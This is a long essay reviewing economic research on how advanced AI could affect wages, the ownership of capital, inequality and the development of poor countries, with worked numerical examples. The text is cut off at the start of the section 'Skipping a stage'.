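Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion from diminishing returns. In a standard production function, Y = A·L^0.6·K^0.4, increasing labor L a thousandfold while capital K stays fixed lowers the wage by 94 percent. But owners could also build more capital, and if it grew a thousandfold too, the wage in this formula wouldn't change. The argument therefore depends on something people can't easily expand, such as land, so that doubling both labor and capital less than doubles output.

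If wages follow the price of AI, they depend on whether AI companies compete. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model three kinds of workers. As AI improves, workers it can replace earn less, workers it can't replace gain in line with GDP, and workers who build AI gain faster than GDP. A monopolist would slow all three changes by charging more for AI and selling less of it. With many competing owners, replaceable workers would lose more pay than under a monopoly, but there would be more new wealth to share with them.

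### The compute needed to replace a person

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, agrees that machines would set the value of human work but doesn't expect wages to vanish. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which can stay the same size. As compute becomes abundant, AI takes on all of the bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it too. Leaving aside the supplementary jobs that only people do, output becomes

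Y = V × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to do all the work that people do, and V is the output from one unit of compute. Before AI, people and machines multiplied each other's output. Now they only add to it. A worker whose job would take 100 units of compute earns 100 × V, because that is what the worker saves. People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, or AI would take those jobs as well.

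The wage in this formula stays above zero and can hold steady while the economy grows, but the labor share must eventually fall because it is at most H / (Q + H) and Q keeps growing. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, as many as a thousand to a hundred thousand brains. Compute would have to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion people. However, an AI may need far less compute than a brain to do the same job, and the labor share would then fall much sooner. The estimated long-run limit on compute is 10⁵⁴ calculations per second, and near that level labor's share would be practically zero.

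How abruptly wages change depends on whether automation is limited by compute or by software. If AI can already do a job but compute is too scarce to use for it, automation spreads slowly and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and only the right program is missing, a whole profession's pay can drop as soon as someone writes that program.

### How wages can rise and then collapse

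Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, trace the path to full automation. They rank tasks by how much compute each one needs and let machines work their way up the ranking. Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, each as good as a person at any task within its reach. With σ at 0.5, their formulas give these results:

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
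|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation helps workers a great deal. Machines do more of the tasks, and people concentrate on the rest, which limit how much the economy can produce. Later, too many people compete for too few tasks. Once machines can do ten elevenths of the work, workers are no longer scarcer than machines, and each worker earns the same as a machine. By then, wages have fallen almost 80 percent from their peak, even though machines still can't do everything.

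More machines would delay this. With a hundred machines for every worker, the wage wouldn't reach its lowest point until machines could do about 99 percent of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the building of capital. With the values they chose, wages keep growing in the long run as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18 percent a year. In their business-as-usual case, that share shrinks by 1 percent a year and wages grow by about 2 percent.

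In two of their other scenarios, machines can do everything, after 20 years in one and after five in the other. Wages collapse in both, after about three years in the faster one. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation is followed by slow progress on many harder tasks. Wages collapse there too, but they start to recover around year nine, once the economy has built enough capital to make workers scarce again. Even a temporary collapse could ruin anyone who had only wages to live on.

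### What comparative advantage can promise

Useful work can pay less than it costs to support the worker, as the example of the horse and the tractor showed. Comparative advantage, often cited as a reason for optimism, therefore doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on.

Restrepo explains why comparative advantage gives workers little assurance of good wages in this case. In the textbook example, two countries of similar size each specialize, and both gain from trade. When one country is far larger, it may produce both goods and set their prices, which the small country has to accept. AI would be the large country, and human workers the small one. If it would cost $4 a day in compute to do a person's job, nobody will pay the person more than $4 a day, however well the job suits them.

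A better version of the optimistic argument is that compute would be expensive because it has so many valuable uses. If the compute needed to replace a nurse could instead do drug discovery worth $1,000 an hour, hospitals might be willing to pay the nurse hundreds of dollars an hour. This would hold as long as compute was hard to expand. But high prices would give chipmakers and data center owners a reason to build more, and competition would push the price of compute down toward the cost of building and running the hardware.

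People could also ignore AI and trade with each other. Restrepo imagines a zone where people produce everything as they did before AI. They could earn their old wages there, so employers outside would have to offer at least as much. He therefore concludes that total wages would be higher with AI than before it.

Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no compute, where human skill is the only scarce resource. But today's workers owe much of their pay to tractors, buildings, land and electricity. People in an economy without compute would have to own these or outbid a far richer AI economy for them. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is consistent with this, since wages end up exactly where they would be without machines. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails for wages alone if land or energy is scarce. He adds that combined income from wages and land would still rise, which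 would benefit landowners.

Scarce resources also worsen the outlook for wages in Korinek and Suh's model. When they add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that accounts for 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25, even though machines can never do some tasks. Trammell and Korinek, who survey models of growth under advanced AI, conclude that wages under full automation could rise or fall, depending on natural resources, whether doubling all inputs doubles output, and which kinds of technology improve.

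### The value of the last human tasks

The gloomier results all depend on machines doing nearly everything, and many economists think that is much further off than AI's progress on any one task suggests. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs (σ) is 0.5, an infinite supply of software would make the country only about 2 percent richer if nothing else changed, because other inputs limit most of the economy.

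Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that in the US sectors they studied, machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Growth did not explode even after decades of automation, because the tasks people kept held back the rest. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

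Workers could do extremely well while some tasks are still left to people. In Korinek and Suh's model, with unlimited machines, the wage would be 100 times what it would be with no machines if 10 percent of tasks were left to people, and 10,000 times if 1 percent were left. With only ten machines per worker and 10 percent of tasks left, it would be just 1.2 times the no-machine wage. Workers crowded into the last human tasks would therefore get rich only if enough capital exists by then.

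The dispute is largely about how long weak links last. According to Bayesian Investor's critical blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the fastest case that Jones and Tonetti consider has growth reaching 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, because he or she expects automation to come sooner than they allow for. Past automation is a good guide as long as AI leaves people a steady supply of tasks they do better. Superhuman AI would leave few such mental tasks, since it could decide which calculations to do as well as do them. The remaining weak links would be physical work, until robots could do it, and tasks that the law or customers reserve for people.

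### Work that people want from people

Some customers want a human even when a machine does the job equally well. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It could include much more than concerts and ballet. AI could take over the paperwork and phone calls that fill much of a doctor's day, but the doctor would still have a job if patients will pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person.

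Imas and his colleagues tested the preference with real money. They asked people what they would pay for an art print, telling some that a person had made it and others that AI had. When the print was unique, people valued the human version much more. When there were 500 copies, they offered far less for the human version, but the same amount for the AI version. Buyers seemed to be paying for a connection with the artist. Horses had no such advantage, because passengers didn't mind what pulled the carriage.

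The relational sector could keep wages high even with a small share of people's spending. In Hanson's model, labor's share is 25 percent before machines replace people. If human-only services keep 5 percent, wages return to their old level once the economy has grown fivefold. At the growth rate he calculates for this case, that takes about five years, and wages keep rising afterwards. Korinek and Suh get a similar result if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests.

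There is good reason to doubt that the share would hold up. People prefer humans today partly because humans do the work better, and that part of the preference would disappear once machines did it better. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were equal to a team of the world's best, knew them perfectly and was always available. Most parents of a sick child would surely choose a better diagnosis over a human doctor.

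The economist Philip Trammell questions whether people would spend much of their new wealth on human services, because AI might invent new goods faster than people can think of new services to offer each other. A Mongolian herder centuries ago might have predicted that once people had enough horses, yurts and yogurt, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, inventors came up with thousands of other things to buy, and singers still get a tiny share of spending. But people did move much of their spending to services as factory goods became cheap, and many of those services involve human contact. Economists have hardly begun to measure how much extra people would pay for a human in ordinary jobs, so nobody can say yet whether the share of spending on human work would be closer to 5 percent or to zero.

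### Jobs and pay so far

The clearest sign of displacement so far is among the young. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early research. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13 percent relative fall in US employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, with little effect on older workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a young person's employer had adopted AI, which is a serious problem for the theory that AI caused it. Tsyvinski's indirect evidence on job postings at US firms points the other way.

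Research on the wider economy shows smaller effects from AI. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had barely changed. According to Davis, employment in sectors highly exposed to AI has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there haven't fallen.

Steady wages are weaker evidence against displacement than they seem. Employers rarely cut the pay of people they keep, so lower demand for workers tends to reduce the number of jobs first. Korinek and colleagues tested how much this matters in their extreme scenario. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive workers' pay would end 42 percent lower than it would without AI, with hardly any extra unemployment. If wages adjusted very slowly, their pay would end about 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of them would be unemployed. Slow hiring with steady pay could therefore be either the start of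 displacement or an ordinary hiring slowdown.

Karger and colleagues also asked economists and other experts about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. On average, the economists gave a 61 percent chance to either this scenario or a more moderate one, in which AI can do almost any five-day freelance programming job.

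Even assuming rapid progress, the economists' forecasts for 2050 were for growth of 3.5 percent a year and a fall in the share of adults in the labor force to only 55 percent, from 62 percent now. The experts as a whole attributed about half of such a fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, the economy grows by 18 percent a year once machines can do everything.

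The experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Karger and colleagues had reminded them that regulation, social norms and practical problems could delay its use. The economists were in effect predicting that these obstacles, together with the remaining bottlenecks, would keep most people in work for twenty years after AI had overtaken them at most tasks. They were much less sure of this than of their ordinary forecasts, and they thought a far wider range of outcomes was plausible.

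## Ownership, saving and inequality

If machines do most of the work, what people earn depends largely on what they own. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless governments redistribute heavily or a war or reckless heir breaks up the fortunes. Rich people save more of their income than poor people and get better returns on their savings. In December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future. Their argument applies even if many separate families each decide how much to save and no single owner dominates.

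### Why piling up capital used to raise wages

As long as capital and labor are gross complements, like the hammers and carpenters in the workshop, a family that builds up capital makes other people's capital a little less valuable. Trammell and Patel compare such families to the owners of oases in a desert. One owner can earn more by digging a new oasis, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that they earn less in total. Similarly, adding machines and factories has tended to lower the return on capital and raise wages.

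Whether capital's share of income rises or falls as capital accumulates depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ). If σ is constant, then

capital share / labor share = (α / (1 − α)) × (K / L)^((σ − 1) / σ)

K is capital, L is labor, and α is capital's share at the start, when K and L are both set to 1. When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so capital's share rises toward 100 percent as K grows relative to L. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and the share falls toward zero. The table shows capital's share if it starts at 40 percent.

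| Capital relative to labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.25 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 times as much | 6% | 51% | 68% |
| 100 times as much | 0.7% | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.07% | 73% | 95% |

In rich countries, capital's share has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent. This is consistent with σ below 1 because L has grown along with K: new technology has made each worker more productive, which has the same effect in the formula as adding workers.

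Piketty thought that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, had been above 1 all along. But Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the US economy. Among countries with the latest technology, capital also tends to receive a smaller share of income in those with more capital per worker. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labor, which suggests that labor is the scarce input. By contrast, if a country had a hundred workers and a thousand equally good robots, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better.

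Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century, when both had less capital relative to output than before or since. If σ were below 1, capital's share should have risen, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel point out that both governments regulated capital unusually tightly at the time. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who found that the amount of capital and its share moved in opposite directions, as expected if σ is below 1, once he left out housing and corrected for depreciation and changes in prices.

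I find their case about the past convincing, and it makes their forecast more worrying. If σ has been below 1 for centuries, societies have relied on the correction without noticing it. Full automation would take it away, and societies would have little experience of living without it.

### Who owns American capital now

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income and 0.75 for US wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone kept their current share of wealth, all wealth earned the same rate of return and wages fell to zero, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

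But some kinds of wealth would probably earn higher returns than others. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or electricity. The land under it may not contribute much either. The price of a median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so homebuyers are mostly paying for the building and for being near other people.

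Companies would gain much more from automation, and fewer people own them. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of Americans held 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 percent held 39 percent, and the bottom half held 1 percent. This distribution implies a Gini coefficient of at least about 0.9. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares at all.

### Two families who start equal

Even if everyone starts with the same amount of wealth, gaps can open because some people save more than others, which adds to any inequality in initial ownership. For example, two families might each start with $1 million in a fully automated economy where nobody earns wages and every investment returns 20 percent a year. If one family saves 90 percent of its income and the other saves 50 percent, the first family's wealth grows by 18 percent a year and the second's by 10 percent.

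After 30 years, the frugal family has $143 million, about eight times the other family's $17 million. It has about 68 times as much after 60 years and about 1,100 times as much after a century.

The family that saves less lives better for about the first 23 years, until the frugal family catches up. In the first year it spends $100,000, while the frugal family spends $20,000. The people who chose to spend more may never regret it, though their great-grandchildren might wish they had saved.

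Suppose there are a million families of each kind. After 30 years the frugal families own 89 percent of all wealth, but each owns less than a millionth of it, so no family has gained the power to dictate to the rest.

In an economy that still needed workers, the frugal families' investments would partly reduce their advantage by lowering the return they earned and raising the wages of families that saved less. In the automated economy, the return stays at 20 percent and nobody earns wages.

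*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a milder forecast by the writer Rudolf Laine. If everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return, so inequality stays the same instead of growing. This requires people to save at the same rate too. Alexander illustrates how quickly their wealth could otherwise diverge with an example in which everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year and investments briefly return a thousandfold a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all has only the next $50,000.

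Attitudes to risk could also make some people richer than others who earn and save the same amount. Suppose a yearly gamble is equally likely to double the money bet or lose 60 percent of it. On average it gains 20 percent. But someone who bets all their wealth each year loses a fifth of it over one good year and one bad one, since 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Someone who bets a third of their wealth each year gains about 7 percent over the same two years, and someone who bets a tenth gains about 3 percent. The Kelly rule is a formula for the share of wealth to bet so that wealth grows fastest in the long run, and here that share is a third. Trammell and Patel note that if people save equally and have the same opportunities, those who invest roughly by this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything, given enough time.

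### Investments that only the rich can make

The rich often earn higher returns because good investing has fixed costs. A large fund can pay for better managers and research. Piketty found that the biggest US university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. In the example, a frugal family that earned a 25 percent return instead of 20 percent would, after 30 years, be three times as rich as the other frugal families and 25 times as rich as the families that saved half.

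Much of the fastest growth happens in young companies before they sell shares to the public, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own part of them. Private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by the time Trammell and Patel wrote. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology it wants to keep secret. A large investor can send experts to inspect the technology, but a small one has to guess what it is worth and so will pay less for a share.

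Today, new founders keep joining the rich. If AI takes over founding companies too, people will no longer be able to get rich that way, and the new fortunes will go to whoever paid for the AI. Companies might also stop going public, because if a few people held almost all the wealth, raising money from everyone else would bring in too little to justify the paperwork.

AI could also help small investors by pooling their savings cheaply and judging secretive companies as well as any expert could. Trammell and Patel think this might narrow the gap in returns but probably not close it. I would put more weight on this possibility than they do, because superhuman AI would make expert judgment cheap, and its cost is a large part of what keeps small investors out. The companies would still have to agree to take their money.

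### Heirs and trusts

Today, most people save from their wages when they are young and spend those savings when they are old. The next generation then earns higher wages of its own because the older generation's savings paid for better equipment. Without wages, young people could invest only what someone gave them. If every child received the same grant at birth and it grew by 10 percent a year, an 80-year-old would have 117 times as much as a 30-year-old. Parents with wealth could correct this by passing it on much earlier, but parents without wealth could not.

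What parents pass on besides money, such as education and useful habits, would matter less than it does now because it would no longer raise anyone's income. Mistakes would also be harder to recover from. A family that wasted its fortune today could go back to work, but in a fully automated economy its descendants might stay poor for good.

Families would therefore have a strong reason to limit their heirs' control over inherited wealth. They can already set up trusts that pay descendants an income without letting them spend the underlying wealth. AI trustees could make these trusts stricter, since an AI may be easier to bind to a fixed policy than a person is. Charitable foundations could also grow very large. US law requires them to pay out 5 percent of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 20 percent would still grow by about 15 percent.

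High returns can easily make up for dividing a fortune among several children. If the frugal family splits its $143 million among four children after 30 years, each gets about $36 million, still twice what an only child would get from the family that saved half. Some very rich people might use new technology to have thousands of children, as Alexander suggests, but others wouldn't, and their fortunes wouldn't be split that way.

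### Whether labor's share has to vanish

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but thinks that a share of 100 percent requires much stronger assumptions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital must keep growing relative to labor forever. People will keep adding capital only while the next machine earns enough to cover its loss of value (δ) and reward savers for waiting (ρ). For capital to grow without limit, its return must therefore stay above δ + ρ however much capital accumulates.

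Suppose that, in the formula above, σ is 2, capital's share starts at 40 percent, and yearly output is a third of the value of the capital stock. An extra dollar of capital then adds about 13 cents a year to output, and this falls toward a little over 5 cents as capital accumulates. If machines lose 5 percent of their value a year and savers want a 4 percent annual return, an extra dollar of capital must add at least 9 cents a year for them to keep investing. They stop adding capital when there is nearly five times as much per worker as at the start, and capital's share has reached about 59 percent.

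If AI also doubled what the economy could produce from the same capital and labor, the extra output from each added dollar of capital would never fall below about 11 cents a year, and capital would grow forever. But better AI also makes old machines obsolete. Albrecht thinks cutting-edge AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value each year. If savers want a 3 percent return on top of that, a dollar of capital would have to earn 33 cents a year, far more than 11, and capital would again stop growing relative to labor.

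Trammell and Patel envision much higher returns in a future where robot factories build more robot factories without human help. A factory that could copy itself within a year would return around 100 percent a year, enough to cover even very fast obsolescence. Land, energy and minerals would presumably limit this growth eventually. But natural resources currently account for only about 5 percent of the world's income, so the limit could be a long way off.

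Inequality could also reach record levels long before labor's share of income fell to zero. Suppose capital's share stopped rising at 75 percent, with wealth as unequal as it is in the United States today. If wages had a Gini coefficient of 0.4 and the best-paid people were also the wealthiest, the coefficient for total income would be about 0.66, above South Africa's record. Albrecht's objection is a good argument against the claim that all income will go to capital, but it gives little reason to worry less about inequality.

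Trammell and Patel say that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht also doubts that this remedy would work. If savers insist on earning 5 percent after tax and the government takes half of all capital income, investments must earn 10 percent before tax. Those that would have earned between 5 and 10 percent no longer go ahead, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop people from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing.

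This is a serious problem while most people live on wages. It matters less as wages shrink, because workers can't lose more in wages than they earn, and the government can pay the tax revenue out to them. The remaining drawback is slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept. They expect the tax to slow growth more than it would today, since an automated economy would grow mainly by adding capital.

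The taste for human work, discussed in the section on wages, could also keep labor's share high. Trammell examines this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), using an imaginary society whose satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human-made ones. These people care far more about machine-made goods, which can give them up to 10 units of satisfaction, while human-made goods can give them only 1. But they get tired of having more of the same. If L stays at 1, human work gets 12 percent of their spending when K is 2, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

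Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to fall toward zero, partly because AI would keep inventing new goods, as his Mongolian example illustrates. People's time is also limited, so spending an evening at a human concert would mean giving up something that machines had made more enjoyable.

He adds that rich people may compete over how much they own instead of what they buy. Two billionaires who each wanted to be the richest would save nearly everything, and in principle their saving alone could push capital's share toward 100 percent.

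### Whether today's owners would stay on top

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but thinks some of their unstated premises are absurd. These are that people will still own the capital, that they will understand it well enough to make sensible decisions, and that everyone will respect their claims, even to whole galaxies. He argues that if AIs could own property, the best investors among them would end up with most of it, and if they couldn't, they would struggle to do business. He also notes that societies have often taken property from rich groups with little power, and human owners would be such a group in a world run by AI.

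This is a strong reason not to treat the forecast as a prediction about the distant future. Trammell and Patel themselves say they only want to explore what follows from Piketty's model. The nearer future may be more orderly, especially without a single dominant owner. Alexander suggests that if several AI companies, or many smaller groups with open models, held each other in check, none of them could gather enough allies to overthrow the government, and ordinary law would continue. I think that would protect property fairly well against a coup, but it would do less for small investors if the powerful parties all agreed to change the rules.

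People could also lose their economic lead even if the law fully protected their property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares human owners in an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Industrialists who started with far less wealth overtook the aristocrats within one or two centuries, peacefully in many countries. The aristocrats had seemed certain to stay ahead because they owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed huge investments. But land had been the main form of capital, and factories earned higher, though riskier, returns and could expand much faster. AI could similarly create new kinds of capital that today's owners fail to buy in time.

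Unlike aristocrats, modern investors can buy an index fund, which holds a small piece of every large company. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who commented on Trammell and Patel's essay, doubts that this would be enough. During rapid change, the most valuable new assets may not be in any index yet, and AIs would know about them before people did. He expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. In a discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one reader questioned whether the aristocracy was ever a single class with a common interest. The reader also finds a peaceful loss of wealth to AIs less troubling if the AIs deserve a future as much as human children do. That moral judgment doesn't help people who need the income.

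Laine expects existing wealth to matter more than ever. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, yet SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded two years later, has been far more successful. The most talented people are hard to identify, and many won't work for whoever pays the most. If the best engineer were an AI, anyone with enough money could rent a thousand copies, and a newcomer with talent but no money would have nothing special to offer.

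Laine's critics answer that "capital" is too broad. An ice cream truck and a rare earth refinery are both capital, but only the refinery is likely to become a bottleneck for AI. The largest gains would go to the owners of whatever was scarcest, such as chip factories and power plants, and what was scarcest could change from year to year. Alexander points out that IBM did not get rich from the computing revolution, or Yahoo from the internet.

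Both sides could be right, because owners as a group could gain at the expense of workers while individual fortunes rose and fell. But shifts in wealth among owners wouldn't help people who had nothing to invest.

### Being poorer than others and being poor

Workers' income doesn't have to fall when their share of total income does, as the wage scenarios for 2030 showed. In the table of capital shares above, if σ is 2 and capital per worker grows a hundredfold, labor's share drops from 60 percent to 13 percent. But output grows about 21-fold, so wages are 4.6 times as high as before. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) describes a scenario in which labor's share falls to 22.9 percent while the economy grows by 10 percent a year. After about ten years at that rate, 22.9 percent of the economy would be as much income as 60 percent is today.

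Wages might also collapse, as they do in models where machines become perfect substitutes for people before there is enough capital. About a quarter of Americans have nothing to invest, so high returns would not help them. If wages collapsed, they would depend entirely on family, charity or the state. But the transfers could be small compared with the economy. If output grew 20-fold, 5 percent of it would equal everything the country produces today. Whether anyone was left destitute would then be a political choice, and would have little to do with how unequally the other 95 percent of output was divided.

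Mowshowitz doesn't mind extreme inequality in itself. He says "Sign me the hell up" to a world where strangers own galaxies but everyone he loves has a thousand times what they have now and never grows old. He cites a review of studies in *Nature* which found that economic inequality isn't necessarily linked to poor well-being or mental health. Patel, however, thinks such gaps would be hard to justify even if nobody were poor. I mostly agree with Mowshowitz about comfort, but he also concedes that great wealth can turn into power, and power depends on how much people have compared with others.

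The family that saved half of its income has $17 million after 30 years and may have everything it needs. But a frugal family has about eight times as much to spend if the two bid for the same stretch of coast or back opposing candidates in an election. The difference might matter less in a lawsuit between them, because beyond a certain point better lawyers may not change what the evidence shows.

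## Rich and poor countries

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than its richest ones. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries' abundant, poorly used labor. Poor countries can grow by importing existing equipment and methods and putting their people to work with them, while rich countries have to develop new technology to keep growing. If machines can produce without workers, poor countries lose this advantage. The gap between countries could then last, as it can between two families who start with different amounts of wealth.

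### From rice to factories

Around 1970, advisers told South Korea to concentrate on growing rice. The South Koreans built factories instead, because no country had become rich by growing rice. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) describe the route that much of East Asia took. Low-wage, mostly unskilled workers made simple goods for export, which brought in foreign currency and tax revenue while companies learned to make more complicated things. Few people expected this. In the late 1960s the economist Gunnar Myrdal predicted that Asia would never develop, and his mistake is a reason to be careful with forecasts about which countries can't catch up.

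Korinek and Stiglitz expect that poor countries will no longer be able to develop by manufacturing goods for export. Manufacturing's share of jobs is already falling worldwide, the jobs that companies can send abroad may also be the easier ones to automate, and a highly automated factory can move back to a rich country.

### Two countries before and after automation

Suppose two countries have equally skilled people, use the same methods and save 20 percent of their income. The rich one has $200,000 of capital per person and the poor one has $20,000. Equipment loses 5 percent of its value a year, and labor earns 60 percent of income. After full automation, a machine that costs $6,500 can do anything a worker can, and every dollar of capital produces a dollar a year.

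| | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Capital per person | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| **Before automation** | | |
| Income per person | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Wages per person | $12,000 | $30,000 |
| Yearly output from an extra $1 of capital | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| **After full automation** | | |
| Income per person | $26,500 | $206,500 |
| Wages per person | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Yearly output from an extra $1 of capital | $1 | $1 |

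Before automation, the rich country has ten times as much capital as the poor country but only 2.5 times as much income, because it has no extra workers to use the extra equipment. An extra dollar of capital produces four times as much in the poor country, so foreigners have a good reason to invest there. Even without foreign investment, the poor country's income would rise from 40 percent of the rich country's to 78 percent in 30 years.

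After automation, investors gain nothing by choosing the poor country. The rich country has almost eight times as much income per person, and still more than seven times as much 30 years later. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' relative incomes would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with.

Average income in the poor country still rises by a third at once and passes the rich country's old level within five years. But wages fall by almost half and stay there, so all later growth goes to the machines' owners. If they live abroad, much of it leaves the country.

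A poor country could also catch up by saving more. If it saved 30 percent of its income while the rich country kept saving 20 percent, it would catch up in about 24 years. Saving that much would be hard for people who have just lost half their wages, and the rich country might start saving more too.

The example makes the old route look somewhat better than it is. Imported equipment is of little use without suitable institutions and education, and many countries have never managed to get both.

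### How a whole country can lose

Each country in the example makes everything for itself. Countries that live by selling cheap labor to others could become poorer in absolute terms, because the price of what they sell could fall. Korinek and Stiglitz show this with a simple formula for world output:

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Automation raises capital's share of income. If the world has three units of capital per worker, in units chosen so that automation is profitable above one unit per worker, and capital's share rises from 0.4 to 0.5, world output rises by 12 percent but the wage falls by 7 percent. A country with nothing to sell but labor loses the full 7 percent. A country needs about 27 percent of the world's average capital per worker to break even.

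A crowded country that exports clothes and imports food would be in the most danger. If machines make the clothes more cheaply, the workers' wages could drop below the cost of their food.

These are short-run effects. As in the wage models, owners may later build enough capital to push wages back up, but scarce land or minerals can keep wages permanently lower. A government could tax the winners in its own country to compensate the losers there, but no institution does this between countries on nearly the scale needed.

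### Oil, minerals and sites for data centers

Some countries might catch up by selling the resources that machines need. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are building data centers in the Gulf because of the oil, regardless of the local workforce. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates already rank among the top 25 countries for AI development and computing capacity, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*.

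This can work for a small country, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income. A country with one thousandth of the world's people and 2 percent of its resource income would get the world's average income per person from resources alone. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 percent of the world's people. If it owned every mine, oil field and farm on Earth, they would provide only 28 percent of the world's average income per person. It owns far less than that, and even the resources inside a country's borders may belong to foreigners, who own about half of South Africa's.

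The 5 percent resource share could rise. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, if machines can fully replace workers and the return on capital settles at a fixed level, all the long-run gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources. Trammell and Patel also presume that the resource share will approach 100 percent once solar panels and robot factories start to fill the planet, though they think it may stay low for a long time. Resource exporters could therefore do badly for decades and very well afterwards. AI may also reduce the need for a particular resource, so oil exporters could fare quite differently from exporters of rare earth metals.

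Cheap sites for data centers are probably a weaker asset than oil. Automated plants can go almost anywhere, so a country that charged a high rent or tax could lose the next plant to a neighbor. Countries also need reliable electricity to compete. Sub-Saharan Africa has 0.6 percent of the world's data center capacity, and only 5 percent of its facilities are ready for AI.

### Countries that make the chips

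Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are much harder to replace than a data center site. As long as nobody else can build equally good factories, some of what these companies earn reaches their home countries through wages, taxes and local shareholders.

South Korea developed by starting with low-wage manufacturing and moving into more advanced industries. A country that now exports T-shirts might have to skip most of those steps, because automation could eliminate them before it gets that far. Korinek and Stiglitz think China's economy has changed enough for it to be among the winners. China's working-age population is also shrinking, so some workers whose jobs disappear can retire. But a lead in chipmaking may not last, since superhuman AI could help other countries learn to build chip factories.

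### Skipping a stage

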